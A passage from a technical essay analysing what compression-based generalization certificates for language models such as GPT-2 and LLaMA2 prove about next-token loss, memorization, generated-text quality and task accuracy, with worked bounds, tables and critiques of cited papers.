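How much this matters depends on the compression method. The SubLoRA certificate covers a separately trained network that produces ungrammatical text, so it has little bearing on the GPT-2 that people used. Rounding changes the model less, and many users run rounded models anyway to save memory and computation. For them, the certified model differs from the one in use mainly by the smoothing.

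One can also try to carry a guarantee over from a compressed model to the original. In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) certify a simple surrogate model, then measure how often it disagrees with the target model on extra data, which need not be labelled. In classification, the target can be wrong only where the surrogate is wrong or the two disagree. If the surrogate errs on at most 12% of cases and they disagree on at most 5%, the target errs on at most 17%. The method doesn't require modifying the target.

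Their GPT-2 experiment is on classifying Amazon reviews, where labels cost money. The advantage disappears for next-token loss, because the label at each position is the token that follows it in the text. Anyone with fresh text can therefore test the original model on it directly.

### The text covered

In their second paper, Lotfi and colleagues argue that the token-level bound is a substantial guarantee even though it doesn't extend to new contexts, because a context seldom determines the next token. To check this, they computed the entropy of LLaMA2-7B's predictions after contexts from Amber. The entropy was high for many tokens and, on average, as high at position 768 as at position 128. A model that had only stored which token came next would therefore often fail if the next token were drawn again for the same context.

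This check uses the model's uncertainty as a stand-in for the text's unpredictability, which can't be measured directly because an article's author can't go back to the five-hundredth word and write the next one again. The certified quantity is well defined mathematically, but for long contexts it can only be approximated.

Known contexts are the relevant ones for some uses, such as antibody design, where biologists often start from an existing sequence and change the amino acids at particular positions. For a model with 94 million parameters trained on antibody sequences, Lotfi and colleagues obtained a bound of 1.62 bits per token, compared with 4.86 for uniform guessing. A chatbot, however, constantly receives prompts that appear in no corpus. Finzi and colleagues find it intuitive that good prediction after the training contexts should carry over to full sequences, but acknowledge that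 this step is not yet fully understood.

Document-level bounds cover new contexts because they average over whole new documents. However, the first paper by Lotfi and colleagues describes the source of these documents in two ways. It defines the data points as draws from the process that produced the corpus, but a note on independence says that the researchers draw them from the dataset itself. On the second reading, the 12.12-bit certificate covers only OpenWebText, not web pages in general. The paper also gives a bound of 12.09 bits for sequences of 1,024 tokens, and explicitly states that the randomness there comes from sampling a fixed, finite dataset.

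On either reading, the guarantee applies to text of the same kind as the corpus. Amber contains web pages, Wikipedia, scientific papers, program code, and questions and answers from Stack Exchange, in fixed proportions. Users' prompts have a different mix, and the proof doesn't limit how much the loss can change when the mix changes.

The average can also stay low when a model fails completely on a small part of the corpus. With the smoothing assumed earlier for LLaMA2, the highest possible loss on a token is about 19 bits. If the model had that loss on every token of a kind of text that makes up 1% of Amber, the overall average would rise by only 0.19 bits.

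### What a non-vacuous bound proves

Despite these restrictions, the bounds show something important about learning. If the corpus consisted of tokens drawn uniformly at random, no model could have an expected loss below that of uniform guessing, which is 15.62 bits per token for the GPT-2 vocabulary. A large network could still reach a low training loss by storing the sample, but its file would need about 15.62 bits per stored token. The complexity penalty would rise by more than the training loss fell, so the certificate would stay vacuous.

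A certificate well below 15.62 bits therefore shows, at the stated confidence, that the text has regularities and that the model has captured some of them in a form that applies beyond the sample. This refutes the view that language models only store their training text. The proof assumes nothing about grammar, meaning or the training algorithm.

The regularities might still be very simple, since a model can beat uniform guessing just by knowing that "the" is more common than "thermostat". Lotfi and colleagues therefore compared GPT-2 with Markov chains in their second paper. A Markov chain of order *k* is a table of how often each token follows each sequence of *k* tokens, and a chain of order zero contains only the overall token frequencies. They also trained versions of GPT-2 small that could see only the last *k* tokens, and computed token-level bounds for both kinds of model on OpenWebText:

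| Tokens of context visible | GPT-2 small, rounded (bits) | Markov chain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.9 | 11.3 |
| 1 | 11.1 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 9.0 | 15.3 |
| 4 | 7.9 | 22.4 |
| 1,024 | 7.6 | – |

With zero or one token of context, the chain has the better certificate, because a small table stores simple frequencies in less space than a neural network does. With two or more tokens, GPT-2's certificate is much better. Its best certificate, 7.6 bits, is 2.9 bits below the best for any chain.

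Lotfi and colleagues conclude that their bounds reflect more than low-order statistics and that transformers, the type of network used here, are remarkably good at capturing longer-range correlations. The first conclusion has better support than the second, because most of the certified improvement comes from very short contexts. Going from no context to four tokens lowers the GPT-2 certificate by 6 bits, while the next 1,020 tokens lower it by only 0.3 bits.

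The chains were also weak baselines. The researchers trained them on a million tokens, which they judged sufficient for the chains' performance to converge. The chains handled unseen sequences by mixing in a uniform distribution, whereas practical models of this type usually fall back on shorter contexts they have seen. A better-designed chain might well have a certificate below 10.5 bits.

Both figures are also upper limits, so a certificate of 10.5 bits doesn't prove that the chain's actual loss is above 7.6. Proving that GPT-2 predicts better than every first-order chain would require a lower limit on the loss of the best such chain.

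SubLoRA does worst in the comparison. Its token-level certificate of 10.49 bits only matches the first-order chain's, so a table of adjacent token pairs could account for everything the certificate proves.

In their first paper, Lotfi and colleagues tested the role of word order by shuffling the tokens within each training sequence. A model trained on such text can learn which words occur together but not how they are arranged. The bounds were worse for the shuffled text, and the bound on top-1 error became vacuous. The bounds on next-token loss and on top-100 error (the share of tokens missing from the model's 100 most probable guesses) did not. This suggests that word order contributes to the certificates for ordinary text. It also shows that a model can have a non-vacuous certificate without having learned any grammar.

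### Memorizing and generalizing at once

A model can learn general regularities and still store particular passages word for word. Lotfi and colleagues tested how compression affects these two kinds of learning on number sequences. They generated 984 structured sequences from short arithmetic programs and built a second set by drawing integers at random from those in the first. They trained a separate GPT-2 small on each set for 1,000 passes, then rounded the weights more and more coarsely.

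Accuracy on the random sequences fell much faster than accuracy on the structured ones. This fits the idea behind the bounds, since a rule takes fewer bits to describe than a list of unrelated numbers. The experiment supports a weaker claim than the paper's contrast between memorization and reasoning. The researchers measured accuracy on the training sequences, so the model trained on structured data could have memorized some of them too. The vocabulary had only 12 tokens, and each model learned from only one kind of sequence.

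If large language models behave in the same way, compression removes stored passages sooner than general patterns. A certificate covers only the compressed model, which may then contain less verbatim text than the original.

Even the compressed model could store a lot of text verbatim. LLaMA2-7B at two bits per weight occupies 14 billion bits. If text contains about 3 bits of unpredictable information per token, a file of that size could hold at most about 4.7 billion tokens verbatim. This is only 0.4% of Amber, but it's equivalent to tens of thousands of novels. The actual amount would be lower, because a file used entirely for storage would have no room for a general predictor.

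Storage on this scale would hardly affect the certificate. Each stored bit reduces the loss on a passage that occurs once by at most about one bit, so 14 billion stored bits could lower the average training loss on 1.2 trillion tokens by about 0.012 bits. The complexity penalty for this model is roughly 1.2 bits, a hundred times as large. If the model then had the maximum loss of 19 bits whenever one of the stored tokens was redrawn, the expected loss would rise by less than 0.08 bits. A model can therefore have a low average loss even if it has extensively memorized individual documents, including private ones.

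Memorizing passages that recur throughout a corpus counts as generalization when the measure is next-token loss. For example, a model that has memorized a common software licence will predict its text correctly in new documents.

In their first paper, Lotfi and colleagues write that their results for larger models disprove "the claim that larger LLMs are simply better at regurgitating their training data". If that claim means that larger models only repeat what they have read, a non-vacuous bound for a single large model is enough to refute it. If it means that larger models reproduce more training text than smaller ones, the bounds provide no evidence either way, because an average loss doesn't measure how much text a model can reproduce. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge in the introduction that language models can repeat training examples verbatim.

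The trend is also weak, since the certificates hardly differed between model sizes. In another comparison of sizes, the bounds on classification error were consistently better for smaller models. These networks are poor subjects for studying regurgitation, because their SubLoRA files are so small that they could store almost none of the nine billion training tokens, whatever the networks' nominal size.

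Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, offer better evidence that larger models can generalize more without storing disproportionately more. Their method compresses the course of training instead of the final weights, and involves two networks called the student and the teacher:

1. The student generates many candidate batches of text from its own predictions, using a random number generator whose seed is part of the file.
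2. The teacher, a network that is itself training on real text, selects one batch by a rule that makes the selected text statistically equivalent to a sample from the teacher.
3. The student trains on that batch, and the file records only the batch's position in the list of candidates.

Anyone with the file can repeat the training and obtain the same student, without needing the teacher. Recording each choice takes about as many bits as the KL divergence from the teacher's distribution to the student's, plus a small overhead. If $Q_t$ and $P_t$ are the teacher and student at step $t$, the total is therefore approximately

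$$\text{file size} \approx \sum_t \mathrm{KL}(Q_t\,\|\,P_t).$$

This formula doesn't include the number of parameters. It also leaves out the entropy of the text, because the file doesn't have to reproduce any particular document. Unlike the prequential estimate that Finzi and colleagues used earlier, the file is a valid code from which the model can be recovered. Qiu and colleagues calculate the file's length without building it, because finding the right candidate takes time that grows exponentially with the KL divergence.

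When every model was trained on two billion tokens, the researchers' certificates improved as the models grew, along with the measured test loss. The certificates also improved when the data grew in proportion to the model, up to models with billions of parameters trained on the web corpus FineWeb. For those models, the certificates were better than those four-bit rounding would give even if it caused no loss of accuracy. Excluding the smallest models, the number of bits per parameter fell as the models grew.

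When models were trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the training loss kept falling, but the penalty rose faster, and the best certificate came after about one pass through the data. Additional passes apparently made the model store more about that particular sample. Bounds based on the number of parameters can't reflect this, since that number doesn't change during training.

But the certificate again covers a substitute, the student, which is trained only on selected samples of its own output, while the teacher is trained on the real documents. As Qiu and colleagues note, their code describes the student and not the teacher, so it puts no limit on how many passages the teacher has memorized.

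### Comparison with a held-out test

A much simpler way to certify next-token loss is to set aside 10,000 documents, train the model without them, and then measure its loss on them. Because these documents were not used to choose the model, Hoeffding's inequality applies without a penalty for the model's size. The margin is only the 0.23 bits calculated earlier for a loss range of 19 bits and 95% confidence.

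For ordinary GPT-2, a limit based on validation loss would be far lower than the compression bound. The lightest smoothing in the earlier table, which replaces one prediction in 10,000 with a uniform guess, gives a loss range of 28.9 bits. If GPT-2's validation loss of 4.35 bits came from 10,000 independent documents, the margin would be 0.35 bits and the certified limit about 4.7 bits. The document-level compression bound for the same network is 70.76 bits.

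The held-out limit also covers new contexts and requires no rounding of the weights. Developers can even use the same 10,000 documents to choose among 1,000 finished models, although the union bound this requires increases the margin for a 19-bit range from 0.23 to 0.42 bits. Keeping 10,000 documents out of a corpus of millions barely reduces the training data. The main practical difficulty is making sure that neither the documents nor copies of them are in the training set.

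The held-out test is therefore the better tool for anyone who only wants a reliable number for a finished model. It can show that the model does about as well on new text as on its training text, but it doesn't identify what property of the model causes this. The compression bound offers an explanation based on the model's compressed size. A short file cannot encode enough accidental details of a large training sample to produce a large gap between training loss and expected loss.

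Such an explanation can support predictions about models that have not yet been trained. Finzi and colleagues point out that if the gap shrank more slowly than the training loss as models grew, it would eventually make up most of the loss on new text, and further scaling would help less and less. If compressed size grows more slowly than the amount of data, as Qiu and colleagues found in their experiments, the certified gap shrinks towards zero. This prediction depends on the trend continuing, but a held-out result for one model gives no reason to expect any trend.

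Compression explains only part of the observed agreement between training and test loss. Finzi and colleagues write that the actual gap between the two is usually extremely small compared with the rest of the loss when models make few passes over their data. A penalty of one or two bits allows for a much larger gap. Compression also does not explain why training finds compressible models. Finzi and colleagues link this to the regular way in which loss falls during training, but they do not explain that regularity.

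No compression-based certificate of next-token loss appears to have been published for a frontier model of 2025 or 2026. LLaMA2-70B, from 2023, seems to be the largest language model with a non-vacuous one. Researchers still apply newer methods to small models. For example, *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) reports bounds of 14.84 bits for GPT-2 small and 13.60 bits for Gemma-2B, which has about two billion parameters. Uniform guessing over their vocabularies gives a loss of 15.62 bits for GPT-2 small and 17.97 bits for Gemma-2B.

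Model size is one obstacle. A hypothetical model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bits each and evaluated on Amber's 1.2 trillion tokens, would have an Azuma penalty of about 14.6 bits under the earlier assumptions. Even without the model's own loss, that is nearly the 14.97 bits of uniform guessing. Ten trillion tokens would reduce the penalty to about 5 bits. For closed models, outsiders also can't measure the compressed size without the weights. A held-out certificate needs only the probabilities the model assigns to fresh documents, which the developer can always compute.

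## What a loss bound says about generated text

A bound on next-token loss applies to text that people wrote, whether the bound comes from compression or from a held-out test. One rigorous argument uses such a bound to draw conclusions about text the model writes. It treats excess loss as a distance between the distributions of whole human-written and model-written texts, then limits how much the frequency of any behavioural event (a property that a text has or lacks, such as being grammatical) can differ between them. Each step is a standard theorem, but with the excess loss that current certificates allow, the argument gives no useful limit beyond one or two tokens.

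### From excess loss to behaviour

Let $P$ be the distribution of human texts of $T$ tokens, and let $Q$ be the distribution of texts that result from drawing each token from the model's prediction. The probability of a text is the product of its next-token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum. Averaging over human texts gives the chain rule for KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{x_{<t}\sim P}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big)\Big] = T\varepsilon,$$

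where $\varepsilon$ is the average excess loss per token, here in nats. A model with an excess of 0.1 nats per token has a total KL divergence of 20 nats over 200 tokens.

The right-hand side uses only contexts that people wrote, but $Q$ describes texts in which the model continues its own words. The chain rule therefore already accounts for mistakes that lead to further mistakes.

The next step is the data-processing inequality. Sorting texts into two groups, whether a person or a program does it, cannot make their sources easier to tell apart than the full texts do. If an event occurs in a share $a$ of human texts and a share $b$ of the model's texts, then

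$$a\log\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{1-b} \;\le\; T\varepsilon.$$

Pinsker's inequality turns this into a simpler and weaker limit on the difference:

$$|a-b| \le \sqrt{T\varepsilon/2}.$$

*Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) uses a more general version. If a score's absolute value is at most $B$ for every text, its averages over human and generated texts differ by at most $B\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. Scoring a text +1/2 if the event occurs and −1/2 if it does not gives the formula above.

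With an excess of 0.1 nats per token, the two inequalities give these limits:

| Tokens | Total KL (nats) | Pinsker's limit on the difference | Model's share if the event occurs in half of human texts | Model's share if it occurs in all human texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 22 points | 29% to 71% | at least 90% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 50 points | 10% to 90% | at least 61% |
| 10 | 1 | 71 points | 3.5% to 96.5% | at least 37% |
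| 20 | 2 | 100 points | 0.5% to 99.5% | at least 14% |
| 200 | 20 | none | almost anything | at least 0.0000002% |

The last two columns come from the data-processing inequality. Pinsker's limit rules nothing out beyond 20 tokens, about one short sentence. The sharper inequality always rules something out, but at 200 tokens a property that every human text has could still be missing from almost all of the model's texts.

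A useful guarantee would need a far smaller excess loss. Pinsker's inequality guarantees that every event over 500 tokens stays within 5 percentage points of its human frequency only if the total KL divergence is at most 0.005 nats, or 0.00001 nats per token. Nobody can measure an excess that small, because estimates of the entropy floor vary by much more than that.

A better proof would not help much, because some models do behave this badly. Braverman and colleagues describe one that starts by writing exactly like the human source but at each step has a $1/T$ chance of switching permanently to random words. With $T = 1{,}000$, the model's excess loss on human text is at most about 0.001 nats per token. When it generates 1,000-token texts, 63% of them switch to random words at some point, and about 37% of all generated tokens are random.

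Anyone could add the same defect to a certified model. The rule takes a few lines of code, so the compressed file would hardly grow, and the measured loss would rise by at most 0.0014 bits per token. LLaMA2-7B modified this way would still have a certificate of 4.28 bits, to two decimal places. The certified value alone therefore cannot rule out a model whose longer texts mostly end in gibberish. There is no reason to expect ordinary training to produce this exact defect, but the proof includes no premise about training.

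### Premises the certificates do not supply

The calculation depends on how far the loss exceeds the entropy floor, which is unknown. Without a proven floor, the 4.28-bit certificate allows an excess of up to 2.97 nats per token, and Pinsker's limit is above 100 percentage points, and so uninformative, even for a single token. A proven floor of 3 bits per token would still allow an excess of up to 0.89 nats per token. The limit would then be 94 percentage points for a text of two tokens and uninformative for three.

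The proof's penalty alone is enough to cause this problem. In Finzi and colleagues' worked example, the certified gap between training loss and expected loss is 1.8 nats per token. Even if the model's training loss were exactly at the floor, the certificate would still allow an excess of 1.8 nats. With that excess on one token, Pinsker's inequality would allow a word's probability to differ from its frequency in human text by up to 95 percentage points. It would therefore allow a word that people use 2% of the time in some position to appear there up to 97% of the time.

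Smoothing also adds to the excess. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the value assumed earlier for LLaMA2, even a perfect model would have an excess of up to 0.05 nats after smoothing, and Pinsker's limit would be vacuous for texts of 39 tokens or more. This is reasonable, because about one in every 20 tokens of the smoothed text would be random.

The certificates also don't average over contexts in the way the chain rule requires. The chain rule uses new contexts drawn from the human source at every position, but token-level bounds cover only redrawn tokens after contexts already in the data. Document-level bounds average over new documents, but they first divide each document's loss by its length. A two-page note therefore counts as much as a long report, whereas the total KL divergence sums over all tokens. If the excess per token is higher in long documents, multiplying the certified average by a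 typical length underestimates the total.

When the model is prompted with openings of documents from the corpus, the same inequalities limit how far its continuations differ from the human ones, averaged over all the prompts. They do not limit the difference for one particular prompt or for other kinds of prompts.

### When a model continues its own text

Language models read human text in training but their own text in use, a mismatch usually called exposure bias. Researchers have long disagreed about how much it matters. Critics of next-token prediction argue that small errors must build up. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) sets out the argument in its simplest form. Suppose there is one correct answer, and the model has a 1% chance of error at each token as long as everything before it is correct. The chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is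 then $1 - 0.99^{200}$, or about 87%.

This calculation fits a long arithmetic problem better than an essay. A writer can continue most sentences in many acceptable ways, so a token that differs from the reference text usually isn't an error. Even after a real error, a model may correct itself. Bachmann and Nagarajan add that a program that checks each step and backtracks could recover a good answer from a model with accurate predictions. They also give the standard defence of next-token prediction, which is that, by the chain rule, a model with exactly the right next-token probabilities generates exactly the right distribution of texts of any length.

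So the dispute is about models that are slightly wrong. Braverman and colleagues took four such models and compared each one's perplexity on human text with the entropy of its predictions as it continued its own text. Both are expressed as a number of equally likely choices, and the two numbers would agree if the model's probabilities were right.

| Model | Perplexity on human text | Effective choices on its own text |
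|---|---|---|
| LSTM, Penn Treebank | 58.3 | 93.1 |
| LSTM with character input, news text | 29.8 | 49.4 |
| Transformer, news text | 28.1 | 34.7 |
| GPT-2, web text | 23.7 | 61.2 |

An LSTM is an older type of network that reads text one word at a time. All four models drifted towards greater uncertainty, and GPT-2 drifted the most, by 1.4 bits per token. GPT-2 also had the lowest loss on human text in the table, although differences in vocabulary and corpus make that comparison rough. The experiment shows that the generated text differed statistically from human text, but not how much worse a reader would find it. The models are also old, dating from 2019 or before.

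Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, tried to measure the accumulation directly. They treat text generation as imitation learning, in which a system learns a task by copying an expert's actions. Their measure of error is the KL divergence from the expert's next-token distribution to the model's. Let $\varepsilon$ be its average in contexts that the expert produced. Over $T$ steps of the model's own text, they take the total error $R$ to lie in the range

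$$T\varepsilon \;\le\; R \;\le\; T^2\varepsilon.$$

The lower end of the range applies when the model predicts as well in its own contexts as in the expert's, and the upper end applies when one mistake can spoil all the remaining steps. The upper limit comes from a theory that assumes the loss at each step is at most 1. KL divergence has no maximum, so the range is not proven for this measure and serves only as a reference for comparison.

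The researchers prompted GPT-2 with 20,000 passages from Wikipedia articles, each 50 tokens long, and let it write up to a total of 512 tokens. A copy of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text served as the human expert. The accumulated error grew nearly quadratically with length, but its size stayed close to the lower limit. The total was 39% above the level expected without accumulation for plain sampling, and 70% above it for the worst decoding method tested. The upper limit would have been several hundred times the level expected without accumulation.

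Arora and colleagues also report that the logarithm of perplexity has a correlation of 0.9997 with the average error in human contexts but only 0.40 with the error per token in the model's own contexts. The first figure is expected because, in theory, the two quantities differ only by a constant. The second supports the view that loss poorly predicts what happens during generation, but it depends on the fine-tuned copy, which may also be unreliable in contexts that no human wrote. An earlier study by He and colleagues, which the paper cites for the opposing view, found that language models can recover from their own mistakes.

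There is also a theoretical case against accumulation. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) analyses an imitation learner that chooses, from a set $\Pi$ of candidates, the one with the lowest log loss on $n$ complete demonstrations. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the distribution of whole sequences it produces satisfies

$$D_H^2(\hat P, P^\star) \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $P^\star$ is the expert's distribution and $D_H$ is the Hellinger distance, another measure of how far two distributions differ. No event can differ in probability between the two by more than $D_H$. The length of the sequences doesn't appear anywhere, because the argument compares the likelihoods of complete sequences.

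The weighted union bound used in the certificates also allows the size of a compressed file to replace $\log|\Pi|$ here. With a 26-kilobyte file and ten million documents, the difference for any event would be at most about 17 percentage points, even for texts of many thousand tokens. This limit is far tighter than any that Pinsker's inequality gives with the certified excess.

The result requires a model that fits the training text at least as well as the true source does. The theorem guarantees this if the set of candidate models includes the expert. Nobody expects a 26-kilobyte file to contain a perfect model of web text, and for larger files the limit is too loose to be informative. LLaMA2-7B at two bits per weight would need nearly 20 billion documents before its limit fell below 100 percentage points. The paper also states its length-independent analysis for deterministic experts, whose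 next action is determined by the situation, but human writers are not deterministic.

These results are consistent because they cover different cases. If the best available model has a fixed excess loss per token, the total KL divergence grows in proportion to length, and the example with random words shows how much harm that can do. If the true distribution is among the candidates, more data reduces the error on whole sequences, and greater length doesn't increase it. The certificates belong to the first case because rounding and smoothing give the certified model some excess loss at every token, and the proof allows for much more.

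Bachmann and Nagarajan are mainly concerned with a different failure, in which the model never learns to predict accurately. Their example is a puzzle where several paths lead out from a central point and only one reaches the goal. The model sees the whole map and has to write out the correct path. During training it also sees the correct path up to the current step, so after the first step it only has to look up which point comes next. It can learn this shortcut without learning to choose the first step, which is the only hard one. In their experiments, both a transformer and a newer type of network called Mamba failed in this way. Training to predict several tokens at once helped in some settings.

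A model can have a low average excess loss and still fail the puzzle four times out of five. Suppose there are five paths of ten steps each, and the model guesses the first step but gets the rest right. Its loss is $\log 5$, or 1.6 nats, on the first token and zero on the others, for an average of 0.16 nats. It solves one puzzle in five. The data-processing inequality gives the same success rate as the minimum for a total KL divergence of $\log 5$, so the bound cannot be improved in this case.

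### Temperature and greedy decoding

All of this assumes that the program draws each token from the model's own probabilities, but most programs change them first. A temperature setting $\tau$ raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to add up to 1, so values below 1 favour likely tokens. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token. Top-k sampling draws only from the $k$ most likely tokens, and top-p sampling draws only from the smallest set of tokens with a total probability of at least $p$.

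The decoding method can have a large effect on behaviour even if the model is almost perfect. Suppose a model gives heads a probability of 51% in texts that report fair coin tosses. Its excess loss is 0.0002 nats per toss, but greedy decoding would produce heads every time. Every report of 20 tosses would then be all heads, an outcome with a probability of about one in a million under the true distribution.

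Arora and colleagues compared decoding methods on a single GPT-2 model, so the loss on human text was the same for every method. Beam search, one of these methods, keeps several candidate continuations and returns the most probable one.

| Decoding method | Extra error from accumulation | Repetition of four-token sequences | Distinct tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 61% | 0.90 | 7,833 |
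| Beam search | 70% | 0.81 | 10,966 |
| Plain sampling | 39% | 0.19 | 23,729 |
| Temperature 1.2 | 25% | 0.16 | 25,225 |
| Top-k, k = 100 | 35% | 0.17 | 26,251 |
| Top-p, p = 0.94 | 49% | 0.22 | 22,582 |
| Human text | – | 0.03 | 28,739 |

The greedy program often repeated itself. In one example, it wrote the same sentence about a naval blockade over and over. Plain sampling mostly avoided this. The researchers conclude that temperature 1.2 gave the best results, but their measures can't establish that, because a string of random tokens would also have little repetition and a large vocabulary. The table does show that one model with one value of next-token loss can produce very different text.

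One can still certify a model after changing its temperature by treating $\tau$ as one more setting in the compressed file and bounding the loss of the adjusted predictor. But a low temperature makes the predictor more confident, and overconfidence raises the loss on human text. In the earlier coin example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the model's probability of heads from 3/4 to 9/10 and its average loss from 1.21 to 1.74 bits.

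Greedy decoding makes the problem worse because it gives every token except the most likely one a probability of zero, so the loss is infinite as soon as a human writer chooses a different token. With LLaMA2-7B, this happens for about 41% of tokens. Smoothing with an $\alpha$ of 0.05 would make the loss finite, at about 8 bits per token, compared with roughly 3 bits for the ordinary model. Readers might well prefer the greedy answer to a factual question, so the decoding method with the higher loss can be the more useful one.

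An event's probability under plain sampling also limits its probability under other methods, but the limit loosens quickly as the text gets longer. If a method never makes a token more than $1/c$ times as likely as plain sampling does, it makes no text of $T$ tokens more than $1/c^T$ times as likely, and the same limit applies to any event. For top-p sampling with $p = 0.94$, $c$ is 0.94, so the limit is about 3.4 times the original frequency over 20 tokens and about 240,000 times over 200.

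The same formula applies to the smoothing in the certificates. With $\alpha = 0.05$, going from the smoothed model back to the ordinary one allows a factor of 2.8 over 20 tokens and about 28,500 over 200. Even a perfect guarantee about the smoothed model's texts would therefore imply little about long texts from the model people run. Removing the random tokens almost certainly improves the text, but the evidence for this comes from reading samples.

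### A certified model that writes gibberish

The SubLoRA network shows that a model with a non-vacuous loss bound can still generate incoherent text. Its certified bound is 12.12 bits per token, well below the 15.62 bits of uniform guessing, yet Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that its text is often ungrammatical. The samples in their appendix are mostly strings of common short words and stray punctuation, with an occasional longer word such as "spirituality" and hardly any phrases that make sense.

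These samples were drawn at a temperature of 0.8, so they don't come from the certified distribution. That distribution gives more probability to unlikely tokens and also includes uniform noise, so its text would probably look worse.

For this network, the excess is about 6 bits per token or more. SubLoRA's validation loss is 10.53 bits, while ordinary GPT-2 has a validation loss of 4.35 bits on the same kind of text, so the floor can't be much higher than 4.35 bits. A loss of 10.53 bits is equivalent to choosing among about 1,500 equally likely tokens. This is still better than guessing uniformly over the whole vocabulary, but a model can do that using word frequencies alone.

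The comparison sample from ordinary GPT-2 is fluent and reads like a sports report, but it describes a team in a basketball league as having good figures for "yards per attempt", an American football statistic. GPT-2 produces the better text of the two models, even though its document-level certificate is a vacuous 70.76 bits and only the other model has a meaningful guarantee at that level.

In their second paper, Lotfi and colleagues present the token-level bounds as a remedy because they are non-vacuous for a rounded GPT-2 and for LLaMA models that write well. This is an improvement, since the guarantee now applies to something close to a model that people would use. But the evidence that these models write well still comes from reading their text. A certified bound of 7.61 bits for GPT-2 small is compatible with either good writing or the defect described earlier, in which most long texts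 end in random words.

Tuning a model for conversation can improve its answers while worsening its certified loss bound. The chat versions of the LLaMA2 models have worse bounds than the base versions. Lotfi and colleagues take this as a sign that dialogue training harms next-token prediction, which is plausible on a corpus of web pages, papers and code. But developers do that training to get better answers, and the loss on such a corpus doesn't measure how good the answers are.

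Finzi and colleagues concede that the gap in quality between generated and natural text may matter more than the loss. For a quality score $f$, this gap is the difference between the average of $f$ under $Q$ and its average under $P$. Braverman and colleagues apply Pinsker's inequality to the same quantity.

Braverman and colleagues also show how one could close the gap for a single chosen score. Multiply the model's probability for each whole text by $e^{\beta f}$, rescale, and choose the $\beta$ that gives the lowest loss on human text. The average score then matches the human average exactly, and the loss per token falls by at least

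$$\frac{(\text{gap})^2}{2\sigma^2 T},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is an upper limit on the variance of the score. For an event that the model produces 50 percentage points too often in texts of 500 tokens, $\sigma^2$ is at most 1/4 and the guaranteed reduction is 0.001 nats per token. Correcting a gross fault in behaviour may thus change the loss by less than anyone would notice.

The exact correction requires a sum over all possible texts, which no computer can carry out. A practical substitute adjusts each word's probability according to how uncertain the model would be about the word after it. For an LSTM, this reduced the perplexity of long generated texts by almost 20 points. The adjustment corrects the drift in entropy, but a similar correction for truthfulness or safety would first need a reliable way to score those properties.

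## What a loss bound says about performance on particular tasks

Small errors add up over a long text, but many tasks need only a short answer, sometimes a single token. For these tasks, a bigger obstacle to inferring performance from a loss bound is that text resembling the task usually makes up a tiny part of the corpus, so it barely affects the average loss. Developers often predict benchmark scores from loss successfully, but they rely on regularities found by experiment, which no certificate includes.

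### The dilution limit

Suppose a task consists of a set of contexts, such as questions about chemistry, together with the correct answer tokens. Let $f$ be the share of the corpus's tokens that are answers of this kind. If $L_{\text{task}}$ is the average loss on them and $L_{\text{rest}}$ the average on all other tokens, the overall loss is

$$L = f\,L_{\text{task}} + (1-f)\,L_{\text{rest}} \;\ge\; f\,L_{\text{task}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad L_{\text{task}} \le \frac{L}{f}.$$

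The inequality holds because no token can have a negative loss. The same limit applies to excess loss, which is never negative on average.

For a task that makes up one millionth of the corpus, LLaMA2-7B's certificate of 4.28 bits per token limits the task loss to 4.28 million bits per token. This adds nothing, because smoothing already caps the loss on every token at about 19 bits. The task would have to make up at least 29% of the corpus for the limit to fall below 14.97 bits, the loss from uniform guessing. If the rest of the text were proven to have an entropy of at least 3 bits per token, the required share would fall to 11%, which is still far more than any ordinary benchmark would make up.

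A model can therefore lose an ability with almost no change in its average loss. If its loss on a task rises from 0.1 to 5 nats, the probability it typically gives the correct answer falls from 90% to 0.7%. If the task makes up one millionth of the corpus, this raises the overall loss by only about 0.000005 nats. Such a task need not be obscure, since a corpus the size of Amber would contain 1.2 million of these answers.

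A held-out test of the average loss has the same weakness. Hoeffding's inequality would require about ten trillion documents to bring the margin of error down to 0.000005 nats, with 95% confidence and a loss range of 19 bits. Testing the task itself takes far less data. With 1,000 fresh questions drawn at random from the task, the margin on the error rate is 3.9 percentage points.

Certifying top-1 error instead of loss has the same limitation. The bound of about 47.5% for LLaMA2-7B also applies to an average over the whole corpus, so a model could satisfy it and still get every answer wrong on a task that made up 47% of the text.

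### From task loss to accuracy

A low loss on the task itself does guarantee good accuracy when the answer is a single token. Greedy decoding picks a wrong token only if the correct one has a probability of at most 1/2, which means a loss of at least 1 bit. The error rate therefore can't exceed the average task loss in bits, so a task loss of 0.1 bits guarantees at least 90% accuracy. If the task makes up one in a million tokens, the corpus average can guarantee this only if the excess loss is below 0.0000001 bits per token, even when the correct answers are perfectly predictable.

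The same argument applies to the total loss of a longer answer. An average of 0.1 bits per token adds up to 10 bits over a 100-token answer, which guarantees nothing. This is dilution on a smaller scale, since a low average over many easy tokens can hide a high loss on one decisive token.

In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove that the problem is unavoidable for a simple task in which the model must copy a string of zeros and ones. In transformers with common ways of encoding position, changing one symbol affects the output less and less as the input grows. A model that confidently copies all-zero strings of any length will therefore treat a long enough string of zeros ending in a single 1 almost as if it were all zeros, and will write 0 at the end. The other tokens have almost no loss, and numerical safeguards keep the loss on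 the last one finite, so the average goes to zero as the string gets longer. For example, if the last of 1,000 bits has a loss of 10 nats and the others have none, the average loss is only 0.01 nats even though the copy is wrong.

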